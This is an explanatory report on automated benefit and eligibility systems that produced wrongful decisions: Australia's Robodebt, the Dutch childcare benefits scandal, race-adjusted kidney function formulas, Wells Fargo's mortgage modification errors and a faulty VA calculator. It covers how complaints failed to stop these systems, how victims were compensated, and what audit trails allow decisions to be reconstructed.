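Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example of complaints failing to stop a system. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used averaging similar to Michigan's. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes how it worked. The Department of Human Services got a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

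To illustrate the error, suppose the full unemployment payment is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, claims for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. He receives the $7,800 (13 × $600) he is entitled to.

The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, or $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. With that income, his payment should have been:

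**$600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200**

The program calculates that he received $400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so he gets a bill for $5,200 although he owes nothing.

The method can also fail for someone who claims all year. If a woman's income alternates between nothing and $2,000, her correct payment alternates between $600 and nothing, because a payment cannot fall below zero. She should receive $7,800 over the year, but averaging her income gives $5,200 and creates a false debt of $2,600.

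Averaging is accurate for people with a steady income, but many people on benefits do not have one. A judge said in 2021 that this should have been "obvious" to the government, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax records with benefit records, but its staff investigated the differences. Robodebt removed most of that work. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that the number of new debts rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. The scheme's total of 794,000 debts averages about 3,500 a week, nine times the old rate, so the figure of 20,000 must describe a busy period. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips several years old.

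### Warnings from before the launch

Lawyers identified the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that it would not. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

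The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed (quoted in Beach). The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new debts, so stopping the scheme would have left a gap in the budget.

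By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Commission concluded that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. The Commission found that human services minister Alan Tudge instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

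If the government recognised the fault in January 2017, the detection lag was about 18 months and the stopping lag about 34 months. If the debts came at an even rate, more than 500,000 of the 794,000 would have come after that date. If the lawyers' advice counts as recognition, there was no detection lag and all the debts were avoidable.

### Tribunal rulings that settled one debt at a time

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. They first had to go through two internal reviews, although the law required only one. Carney also describes a departmental practice of delaying or avoiding the formal decision a person needed before appealing.

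He estimates that about 400 of the 794,000 unlawful debts, or one in 2,000, ever reached the tribunal. This figure does not measure how well the tribunal decided those cases. It is an estimate because the department had not marked which cases were Robodebts, so officials had to search files by hand for suspiciously identical fortnightly incomes. Nobody knows how many people gave up after an internal review.

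In March 2017, Carney, then a tribunal member, issued the first of his five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But first-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. Each ruling cancelled only the debt under review, and the method stayed in use.

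Carney counts about 210 first-level rulings against the robodebt scheme, none of which the government appealed. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a ruling that could have ended the whole scheme, and Carney cites the Commission's finding that officials avoided appealing for that reason. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews told the Commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

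*Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that another 114 tribunal decisions had accepted averaging in the circumstances. The Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. A defender of the department could still argue that they show the tribunal was divided, but if officials thought the law was unclear, they had a good reason to appeal and get a clear answer.

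The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the scheme as a whole, but Carney reports that it left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. The Commission also found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had helped to produce one of those reports.

### The court case and the refunds

Court action ended the practice, which the tribunal had been unable to do. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and a Federal Court judge ruled against such a debt in *Amato v Commonwealth*. The ruling was public, and its reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on the same method. Carney points out that this route depended on the scheme being illegal. If Parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, the calculations would have been just as wrong, but claimants might have had no way to stop them.

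In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based even partly on averaging, and it had to refund or write off about $1.75 billion. A class action over the scheme produced a further $112 million in 2021, which the government paid out the next year. More than half the recipients got less than $300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

The judge who approved that settlement was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used these documents to reopen the case and allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government settled again, so no court has ruled on that claim.

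Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing*, the first payments should arrive before the end of 2026. The last are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

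Published counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 794,000 | Debts the scheme raised | Royal Commission, cited by Carney |
| 526,000 | People who had those debts | Royal Commission, cited by Carney |
| 433,000 | People with unlawful debts, in the court's account | Beach |
| 381,000 | People from whom the government recovered money | Beach |
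| 648,000 | Members of the class action in 2021 | The New Daily |

The Commission's figure of 526,000 is the best general one. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the Commission, had already used the older figure of 433,000. The class action covers more people, partly because it includes those who received a letter and then supplied income details, which the department used to calculate their debts.

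### What Australia has changed

The Commission blamed the averaging, but its preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and names four oversight bodies that failed to hinder the scheme. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected an unnumbered one that would have ended the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Carney warns that the workings of a future scheme could therefore stay hidden in the same way.

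The most relevant reform concerns how one person's appeal can affect other people's cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers, government bodies and a revived Administrative Review Council about systemic problems in its cases. When a problem goes to the council, the agency has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal can also publish important decisions without naming the claimant.

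The early results are mixed. The first referral concerned another error in assigning income to fortnights. The department had already paused recovery of the affected debts, and the council decided not to hold an inquiry. But the tribunal did not detect a separate fault that made automated penalties for jobseekers inconsistent with the law. The department responsible for the penalties eventually paused them itself. The new tribunal had completed more than 4,300 cases by the end of June 2025, but by July it had published 104 social security decisions.

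Carney considers the reforms necessary but insufficient, because the tribunal can refer only problems that come up in appeals. If one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches the tribunal, it may never hear a case involving a fault that affects 1,000 people.

### Corrected cases and official denials in Michigan

An agency can correct individual cases while denying that they share a cause. *'I just wanted to give up'*, a July 2026 KFF Health News investigation, describes a dispute of this kind over Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities.

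Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025. The state has a Medicaid programme for disabled people who work. Medicaid should also count only half of some disabled applicants' earnings. In September the state refused her application, giving incorrect income information and stating that she was not disabled. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and cut back on doctor's visits. When she phoned for help, staff did not know that the programme for disabled workers existed.

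A lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, helped Noon overturn the refusal. Kolosova believes the eligibility system failed to register Noon's disability, although the state already had the information. She has been unable to get a meeting with officials to discuss the cause. KFF Health News found that the system had also wrongly refused other disabled people or given them more limited cover.

The consulting firm Deloitte has operated the system under contracts worth about $768 million since 2006. It told KFF Health News that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities" and that states own these systems and set their specifications. Michigan's health department said it was not aware of any widespread or systemic problem with how the system handles disability.

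Noon's case does not show who is right, because a faulty rule, a missing data link or one employee's typing mistake could each cause the same refusal. The investigation does not estimate how many people the problem affects. But the state's reply is also weak evidence unless someone has checked the records. Michigan could search for everyone whose record shows a disability but whom the system assessed under the ordinary income limit, then check a sample of those files by hand. That would take far less time than a lawsuit. In Tennessee, which also uses a system built by Deloitte, people sued the state, but not Deloitte, over similar problems in 2020, and a judge ruled in their favour only in 2024.

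New federal restrictions on Medicaid start to take effect late in 2026, and many of them exempt disabled people. A system that fails to recognise a disability could apply the restrictions to people who should be exempt.

### Getting from one appeal to the rule behind it

An agency that groups similar complaints needs far fewer of them before it can act. The benefits system from the first section makes 100 wrong decisions a day. If one in 2,000 leads to an appeal, as with Robodebt, an appeal arrives every 20 days on average. Suppose staff suspect the rule only after seeing five similar appeals. If the appeals go at random to ten offices that do not compare them, about 22 have to arrive before any one office has seen five.

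| How the agency handles appeals | Appeals needed | Average days | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate offices, each waiting for five | about 22 | 440 | 44,000 |
| One shared list, waiting for five | 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Testing the rule after the first success | 1 | 20 | 2,000 |

These figures leave out the time it takes to decide an appeal. If that is 90 days, each row gains another 9,000 wrong decisions.

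The agency can keep a shared list only if it records which rule produced each decision. Nobody did this for Robodebt, so officials later had to search the files by hand.

Testing the rule after one successful appeal need not take much work, because a few randomly chosen cases are enough to expose a rule that is often wrong. The agency can skip the test when the appeal succeeded because of an isolated typing mistake, but it should be more careful about skipping it when the appeal succeeded because of new evidence. Someone who got a Robodebt cancelled by finding old payslips had supplied new evidence, but the rule was still at fault because it had created the debt without enough evidence.

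Somebody then has to act on the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. An agency could go further and keep the rulings from being ignored by naming one official who must decide by a fixed date whether to stop the rule, and who must explain in writing any decision to continue it.

Robodebt also shows why the choice of official matters. Senior officials had the legal advice and a strong reason to carry on. The decision should therefore not belong to whoever promised the savings, and the reasons for it should go to someone outside the agency. Even then, the official may refuse to change the system. Carney reports that when Britain's Universal Credit benefit turned out to have a similar problem with the timing of wages, the government refused to change it because rebuilding the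 system would cost too much. People losing money can at least challenge a refusal that is on the record, although the refusal itself does not help them.

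## What remediation can and cannot repair

Once an agency has stopped using a faulty rule, *remediation* means finding the people the rule harmed, correcting the decisions made about them and compensating them for their losses. How much the agency can repair depends largely on how far the effects have spread before it starts. For example, it can recalculate an unpaid benefit years later, but it cannot give back a flat where another family now lives.

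### Six steps that delay makes harder

| Step | What it involves | What delay makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the fault | Switching off the rule and suspending collection of the debts it created | More people need correction |
| Identify everyone affected | Searching stored decisions, or asking people to come forward | People move, emigrate or die |
| Decide each case again | Applying the right rule to the facts of the time | Payslips and test results disappear, and memories fade |
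| Restore what was taken | Repaying money, or reinstating a benefit or a place in a queue | Interest grows, and staff must untangle later deductions |
| Compensate later losses | Paying for consequences such as fees, a lost job or a lost home | Illness, divorce and other events obscure the cause |
| Correct the copies | Telling creditors, credit agencies and other departments | Others have already acted on the wrong record |

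The order of repairs can vary, but copies of the wrong record should be corrected early, because a debt collector with the old record may keep demanding money after the agency has cancelled the debt. EU data protection law requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But a bank that refused a mortgage because of the old record does not have to reopen its decision.

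### How a missed payment becomes a lost home

An agency can fully repair some losses, such as an unpaid benefit, if it pays soon enough. It can only partly make up for others. A credit agency can delete a false default, but the borrower will already have paid higher interest. Compensation can pay for a course that someone dropped out of, but it can't give back the years they would have spent in a better job. Other losses are permanent, such as a death or years apart from a child.

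A loss can move from one class to the next while the fault runs. Suppose an agency wrongly cuts a tenant's benefit by £300 a month. She falls behind on rent, pays late fees and is eventually evicted. If the agency then refunds only the benefit, the share of her financial loss that it repairs depends on when it acts:

| When the agency corrects the error | Benefit it owes her | Her other costs by then | Share a refund repairs |
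|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | £300 | none | 100% |
| After 4 months | £1,200 | £300 in late fees and interest | 80% |
| After 8 months, when she has lost the flat | £2,400 | £3,600 in court, moving and storage costs and a higher rent | 40% |

That share is q in the accounting formula for H. Here q falls even though the agency repays every pound it withheld. The calculation assigns no value to the flat itself or to a child's change of school.

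The Dutch tax authority reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000 of one mother's childcare benefit, some of it rightly, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, a report of a November 2026 court ruling. The authority took part of the money from her rent and healthcare benefits. From 2017 until 2022 it also seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. She told the court that she had lost her home twice because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

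She eventually received €197,092 and says all of it went on debts. The compensation may have come close to what the authority took, but it arrived after the missing money had already caused losses.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. For well over a decade, until 2019, the tax authority wrongly reclaimed the benefit from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters.

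Software helped choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to officials, who received no explanation of what had raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model took account of whether an applicant had Dutch nationality.

Most of the damage came from human policy. If parents could not prove they had paid a small part of the year's childcare costs, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not document €500 of her own contribution could owe €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this practice until October 2019.

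The criteria for recognising victims also describe officials' conduct. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists stopping a benefit without assessing the individual, demanding too many documents, running "zero tolerance" investigations, failing to ask for missing information, and cutting a benefit over the slightest irregularity. A perfectly fair risk model would have spread the investigations differently, but the parents investigated would still have faced the same demands.

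#### Finding the parents and paying them

Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025. The scheme had recognised 43,753 parents among them as victims. They received an average of about €40,400 in the main assessment, with a minimum of €30,000.

The formula includes 25% of the amount the parent lost and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, counted up to the date of the assessment. Twelve years therefore add €12,000. The state owes more when it is slow to assess a parent, and it also owes interest on most of the late payments.

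The budget for 2020 to 2028 is €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent. Awards in the main assessment total roughly €1.8 billion, less than a sixth of that budget. The scheme also covers debts, children, former partners, further damage and support from local councils. Its central agency alone employs the equivalent of almost 1,900 full-time staff.

Finding people has become harder with time. About 360 assessments were unfinished at the end of 2025, some because officials could not reach the parents or find a current address. Families who had emigrated to 45 countries had registered for support. The scheme was also dealing with the relatives of 541 applicants who had died.

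Seven public bodies had to cancel the debts that recognised parents and their partners owed them, a total of €1.06 billion. The state also paid €215.8 million to private creditors. It generally did not cover informal loans, such as money borrowed from relatives, unless a court judgment or a notary's deed recorded them. Creditors abroad do not have to pause collection, although Belgium's government has agreed to take part.

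#### Claims still open in 2026

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard award, for example because they lost a job or a home, can claim for further damage. These claims are the slowest part of the compensation process. The state had compensated 3,348 of these parents by the end of 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 20,000 claims and expected about 26,000.

The Council of State concluded that month that decisions on parents' actual damage had completely stalled, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*. It stopped imposing penalties for late decisions because they no longer made the agency decide faster. A lower court refused to follow this approach and set a new deadline in three cases, with a penalty of €50 a day up to €15,000, on the grounds that parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a ruling.

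The government wants to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that provides one route to compensation, was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). A letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026) described the target as under pressure.

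#### What money has not restored for the children

Children of recognised parents receive a fixed sum of up to €10,000, depending on age. The Dutch mother's three children received €6,000 to €8,000 each and sued for more. In the November ruling, the court decided that the state also had to compensate their actual damage, because the state could have foreseen how the mounting debts would affect the whole family and had taken too little account of the children. The court treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have since put parliamentary questions to the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

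A government-appointed committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal had played a large part in many decisions to take children into care, because debt put households under severe stress. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* cites recent estimates that almost 5,000 children may have been removed, and reports that only 5% returned. These figures do not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

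About 300 of the children have asked the state to reassess their files. Researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to do this since 2022, but the government has not agreed. A reassessment could help some families resume contact and let others learn whether the removal was justified, but it cannot give them back the years they spent apart.

Lost schooling is easier to compensate in part. Some young people affected by the scandal can have a repayable student grant turned into a gift, which removes a debt but does not provide a qualification.

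### Giving back time on the kidney waiting list

In the United States, some Black patients lost time on the waiting list for a kidney transplant. Doctors use the level of creatinine in the blood to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function. For years, some formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. Patients who are not on dialysis start to gain waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20, so an inflated estimate delayed their start.

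Suppose a formula multiplies a patient's result by 1.16 and her kidney function falls by two points a year. She should start gaining waiting time when her unadjusted result falls to 20, but her adjusted result does not reach 20 until the unadjusted one is about 17.2. She therefore loses about 1.4 years of waiting time.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant list, required race-neutral formulas for estimating kidney function from 27 July 2022, but this corrected only future estimates. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a second policy then let Black candidates receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation.

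UNOS's *Implementation notice* gave hospitals until 3 January 2024 to check their lists. A tool picked out candidates registered as Black, but staff had to examine each case separately, find old test results, recalculate them and apply for a correction. Patients could sometimes supply missing documents.

In the first six months, hospitals completed 6,103 corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years. By then, only 12 of 232 active kidney programmes had certified to OPTN that they had finished. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had gained time, again a median of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' summary of a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues. BlackDoctor Pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* gives the exact number as 21,119 and the total as 51,061, which must mean years. The average gain was therefore about 2.4 years,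 so some patients had lost far more than the median.

The study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. It compared rates before and after the change, so other developments could explain part of the rise. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the increase has since stalled and cites experts who point to barriers that keep patients from getting on the list. Gains from a one-time correction would also tend to level off.

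Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* reports that fewer than a third of eligible candidates obtained a correction, partly because diagnoses came late and some hospitals struggled to retrieve old laboratory data. That share is uncertain, since the 21,119 candidates who obtained one are about 37% of all the Black candidates in the study. Late diagnosis can still prevent a correction, because a patient who first saw a kidney specialist when she already needed dialysis may have no earlier test to recalculate.

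The correction restored patients' priority on the waiting list, which improves their chance of getting a kidney but does not undo the illness they lived with during the extra years of waiting. It applied to people still on the list, so it could not help anyone who had already died waiting.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage calculation

A simple calculation error can have equally permanent consequences. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used software to test whether struggling borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change of terms that makes payments more affordable. In its August 2018 quarterly report, the bank disclosed that the software had overstated foreclosure lawyers' fees. The fees were only an input to the test, and borrowers never paid the inflated amounts, but the error made some borrowers fail it.

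After a wider review, the bank said in its next quarterly report that it had wrongly refused a modification to, or never offered one to, about 870 customers. It later completed a foreclosure in about 545 of those cases.

Wells Fargo corrected the first error in October 2015, almost three years before it disclosed the fault. Related errors affected accounts in foreclosure as late as April 2018. In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against the bank over a broader set of failures. The Bureau concluded that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of modifications and had known of the problem for years before addressing it.

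Rerunning the formula with the right fee can quickly identify who should have qualified for a modification, but not who would have kept their home, because some borrowers default again after a modification. The bank initially set aside $8 million for the 625 or so customers it had identified by August 2018, about $13,000 each, and later offered free mediation. Lawsuits added to the total. A larger payment could help a family buy another house, but would not normally recover the old one from its new owner.

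### Which parts were automated

| | Dutch childcare benefits | US kidney waiting list | Wells Fargo mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Risk scores that selected parents for checks | The eGFR calculation | The eligibility calculation |
| Human policy | Treating parents as suspects and reclaiming whole years of benefit | Using race in the formula, and tying waiting time to its result | Relying on the calculation and proceeding to foreclosure |
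| People | 43,753 recognised parents | More than 21,000 corrected candidates | About 870 customers, of whom about 545 lost homes |
| What the correction restored | Benefits, and relief from recorded debts | Waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years | Some money |
| What it could not restore | Years in care, and childhoods in poverty | Lives and health lost while waiting | Most of the homes |

The closer a fault is to a plain calculation, the easier it is to work out what the right decision would have been. Wells Fargo and the hospitals could replace one number or formula and see what changed. The Dutch scheme has to judge how officials treated each parent, in some cases more than 15 years ago.

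### Bulk correction or individual assessment

An agency that compensates everyone under one rule can act fast, but it pays some people too much or too little. Examining each case lets it match the payment to the loss, but people wait longer. The better choice depends on how many claimants were actually harmed and how much is at stake for each.

Let p be the share of claimants whom the fault really harmed, L the standard payment, a the cost of checking one claim and w the cost to a victim of waiting for the check. If L is about right for the average victim, paying everyone without checks costs less when:

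**(1 − p)L < a + pw**

Suppose 80% of claimants are victims, checking a claim costs £150, and waiting for the check costs each victim £100. Checking then costs an average of £230 per claimant, including the cost of waiting. If the standard payment is £1,000, paying everyone without checking wastes an average of £200 per claimant on people who are not victims, so bulk payment is better. If the payment is £30,000, the waste rises to £6,000 per claimant, and checking is clearly cheaper. The calculation ignores victims whose losses are far above the average, who would still need an individual assessment.

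In the Dutch case, about 25,800 applicants were not recognised as victims. Paying each of them the €30,000 minimum would have cost about €775 million, or only 7% of the scheme's budget. Universal payment would have cost more than this, because an offer without checks would have attracted many more applicants and recognition also brings debt relief and other help.

#### Errors in both directions

The Dutch scheme tried a quick first check, followed by a full assessment. The full assessment recognised about 14,740 parents, a third of the total, whom the first check had missed and who would otherwise have received nothing.

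The newspaper NRC has argued that the scheme also wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents. Much of the dispute concerns parents who lost benefits for not answering letters. Records of sent and received mail could show whether the authority had written to them, but officials did not use these records in the assessments. In its letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied.

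That objection is a good reason not to treat the records as proof, but it does not show that NRC's number is wrong. The government says only a complete reassessment could settle the matter, and it refuses to do one because it promised recognised parents that they would keep their money. Keeping such a promise sacrifices some accuracy, but breaking it would expose people to a second round of demands from the same state.

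The sums can be large. Eerenberg (2026), another state secretary, answered parliamentary questions about a court case. The questioners said that a mother in the case had received €430,250 after the scheme recognised her based on her own account.

#### Precise assessment and the 15-year queue

Individual assessment nearly stopped working for the most complicated claims. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that calculates actual damage and issued about 550 opinions in 2025. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about 16 years. The government estimated 15 years in *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) and asked those parents to choose a faster route.

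The faster routes use standard sums for particular kinds of damage. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show that the reclaimed benefit caused the loss and how large the loss was, and they may receive less than the standard sum. This weakens the case for precise assessment, and so does delay, because assessments become less accurate as evidence disappears.

Standard sums did not guarantee speed either. The plan for 2025 assumed that the foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, would reach 14,000 settlements, but it reached only about 1,300. The foundation still guides each parent through telling their story. Some parents may value this more than speed, but it limits how many people the foundation can help.

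Cancelling public debts was much quicker. Parents did not have to do anything, and the agencies told them within about three months which debts they were cancelling. The cancellation was also imprecise, because it covered most debts from before 2021, whether or not the scandal had caused them. Australia similarly cancelled Robodebts in bulk.

Bulk correction works less well when helping one person can set another back. If every Black candidate had automatically received 1.7 extra years on the kidney list, some who had lost no time would have moved ahead of patients who had waited longer. The hospitals prevented this by checking each candidate individually, but they left out people whose records they could not find.

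For financial remedies, an agency can use the two methods in sequence. It can use its records to refund money and cancel debts in bulk, then pay a standard amount for common consequences as an advance. It can reserve individual assessment for severe losses, and let people keep the advance even if the assessment comes out lower.

### Where digital correction stops

If the inputs to past decisions survive, software can recalculate thousands of cases under the correct rule much faster than staff could by hand. The Dutch scheme has prepared to automate part of the interest it owes parents, which depends mainly on amounts and dates already in its files.

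This works only if the original inputs exist and the agency can find them. Michigan's stored fraud findings, for instance, lacked the evidence of intent needed for a correct decision.

Correcting a record can also lead to new decisions elsewhere. The Dutch tax authority does not count the compensation as taxable wealth, but other countries may. A parent who has emigrated could lose benefits there because the money makes her look better off. The Dutch government considers agreements with those countries to do the same unrealistic.

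Rerunning a program does not address a loan from a sister, an empty flat or a child in care, because these effects are not in the database. Somebody has to ask about them, preferably before they become permanent. The Dutch scheme has an emergency procedure for parents with acute debt problems, which 242 parents had used by the end of 2025. For debts within the scheme, its staff and their partners had stepped in before bailiffs could evict the families or seize their belongings.

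## Audit trails that let decisions be reconstructed

How much an agency can correct with software depends on the records it kept. An *audit trail* is a protected record that lets someone later explain, repeat and correct a decision. An ordinary computer log often isn't enough, because it may record that a program ran at 2:14 a.m. but not which income figure it used.

### What the record has to contain

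| What to keep | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they stood | To repeat the decision with the facts the system had that day |
| The source of each input | To find everyone affected if one employer or laboratory sent wrong data |
| The version of the rule or model | To pick out the decisions that a faulty version made |
| Thresholds and settings | To explain why a score of 71 led to a refusal in May but not in June |
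| The output, including any score | To compare it with the result of a rerun |
| Changes by staff, with names and times | To separate human errors from software errors, and to keep good corrections |
| The notice, with its wording and address | To judge whether the person had a real chance to object |
| The time the decision took effect | To calculate arrears and interest |
| Everyone who received the result | To correct their copies |

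An agency can easily lose the original inputs to a decision when it updates its records. Suppose a system refuses a claim on 3 March because the file shows a monthly income of £1,400. On 20 March the employer corrects the figure to £900, and the database overwrites the old one. Anyone who repeats the decision in June gets an approval and may conclude that the rule has changed or the software is faulty, when the employer's original figure was wrong. To avoid this, the agency has to store, for each fact, the period it describes and the date the agency learned of it.

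The program's code and its tables of fees, tax rates and postcodes all need version numbers. Wells Fargo's mortgage software wrongly rejected some borrowers because the lawyers' fees it used were too high, so a record of the eligibility formula alone might not have revealed the fault.

Records of human involvement can settle disputes about who made a decision. In Michigan, the system's log cast doubt on the agency's claim that an examiner had made Kristen Mendyk's fraud findings. Staff should not be able to edit the records that cover their own work, because the records are reliable evidence only if they are protected from tampering.

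### From one wrong decision to a list of people

With such a record, an agency can start from a single successful appeal and find everyone else with the same problem. An example is the benefits system from the first section, which makes 5,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them wrong each day for 70 days.

The agency first looks for the version that introduced the fault by running the successful claimant's stored inputs through a version from the middle of the system's history. If the result is correct, the fault came later. Otherwise, that version or an earlier one introduced it. Each test halves the number of candidates, so five tests are enough for 32 versions, provided the fault persisted once introduced. If every version produces a refusal, the cause may be an older rule or a bad data source, and staff need to check where her inputs came from.

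Suppose version 32 introduced the fault and has been in use for 70 days. The agency selects all 350,000 decisions that this version made, including the approvals, because the fault may also have caused some wrongful approvals.

The agency should rerun version 32 before trying the corrected version. The results ought to match the originals, and any mismatch points to a missing input or an unrecorded change by staff. The agency then runs the corrected version on the same inputs, with the law and payment rates that applied on each date. If a person had several decisions, the agency has to process them in order, because a wrong debt in April may have been an input to a decision in May.

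The comparison might produce this list:

| Original result | Corrected result | Decisions | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or cut | Paid | 6,900 | Pays arrears and corrects other bodies' copies |
| Paid | Refused | 400 | Has a person decide whether to reclaim anything |
| Any | None, because an input is missing | 600 | Contacts the person |
| Any | The same | 342,100 | Nothing further |

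The remaining 100 victims are among the 600 whose records are incomplete. The list then goes to the staff responsible for redress.

This procedure suits fixed rules better than trained models. An engineer can usually change one line of a rule and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model can alter answers unrelated to the fault. If a retrained model disagreed with the old one in 3% of the 350,000 cases, the list would contain 10,500 names, more than the number of victims, and staff would have to work out which changes were corrections. A rerun also reveals only the effects of a fault already identified, whereas random audits can find unknown faults.

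### The VA's compensation calculator

The VA could not complete the first step for software that helps set payments to some of its most severely disabled veterans. VA OIG's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) concerns an extra payment for disabilities such as blindness or the loss of two limbs. The rules are difficult, so staff must use the calculator and file a copy of its result in the veteran's folder.

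The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the department that pays benefits, had two such calculators, which were supposed to give the same results. The older one was a standalone tool from 2011. The newer one was built into the claims software and had its first documented release in 2017.

In November 2023 the inspector general received an allegation that the newer calculator was wrong for several combinations of disabilities. Reviewers entered those combinations and others they chose themselves. The newer calculator failed on a wide range of them, while the older one was right every time. For a veteran with very poor vision in one eye and only light perception in the other, the newer calculator showed no entitlement, an error of $1,153.65 a month. For a veteran who had lost the use of both feet and one hand, it returned only a message that the request had failed.

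All but one of the errors that affected payment would have underpaid veterans, by between $132.74 and $4,170.59 a month. The other would have overpaid by $373.18. These errors came from test scenarios rather than actual claims, so they do not show how many veterans lost money. Staff may have noticed some of the errors or used the older calculator, and most of the awards in question needed a second signature.

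Officials could not say what had caused the errors or when they began. The department had converted the calculator's rules to a new version in 2023, and the old version was no longer available for comparison, so the errors could have started with the conversion or as early as 2017. The reviewers also could not identify the decisions at risk, because the only way to tell which calculator staff had used was to open individual folders.

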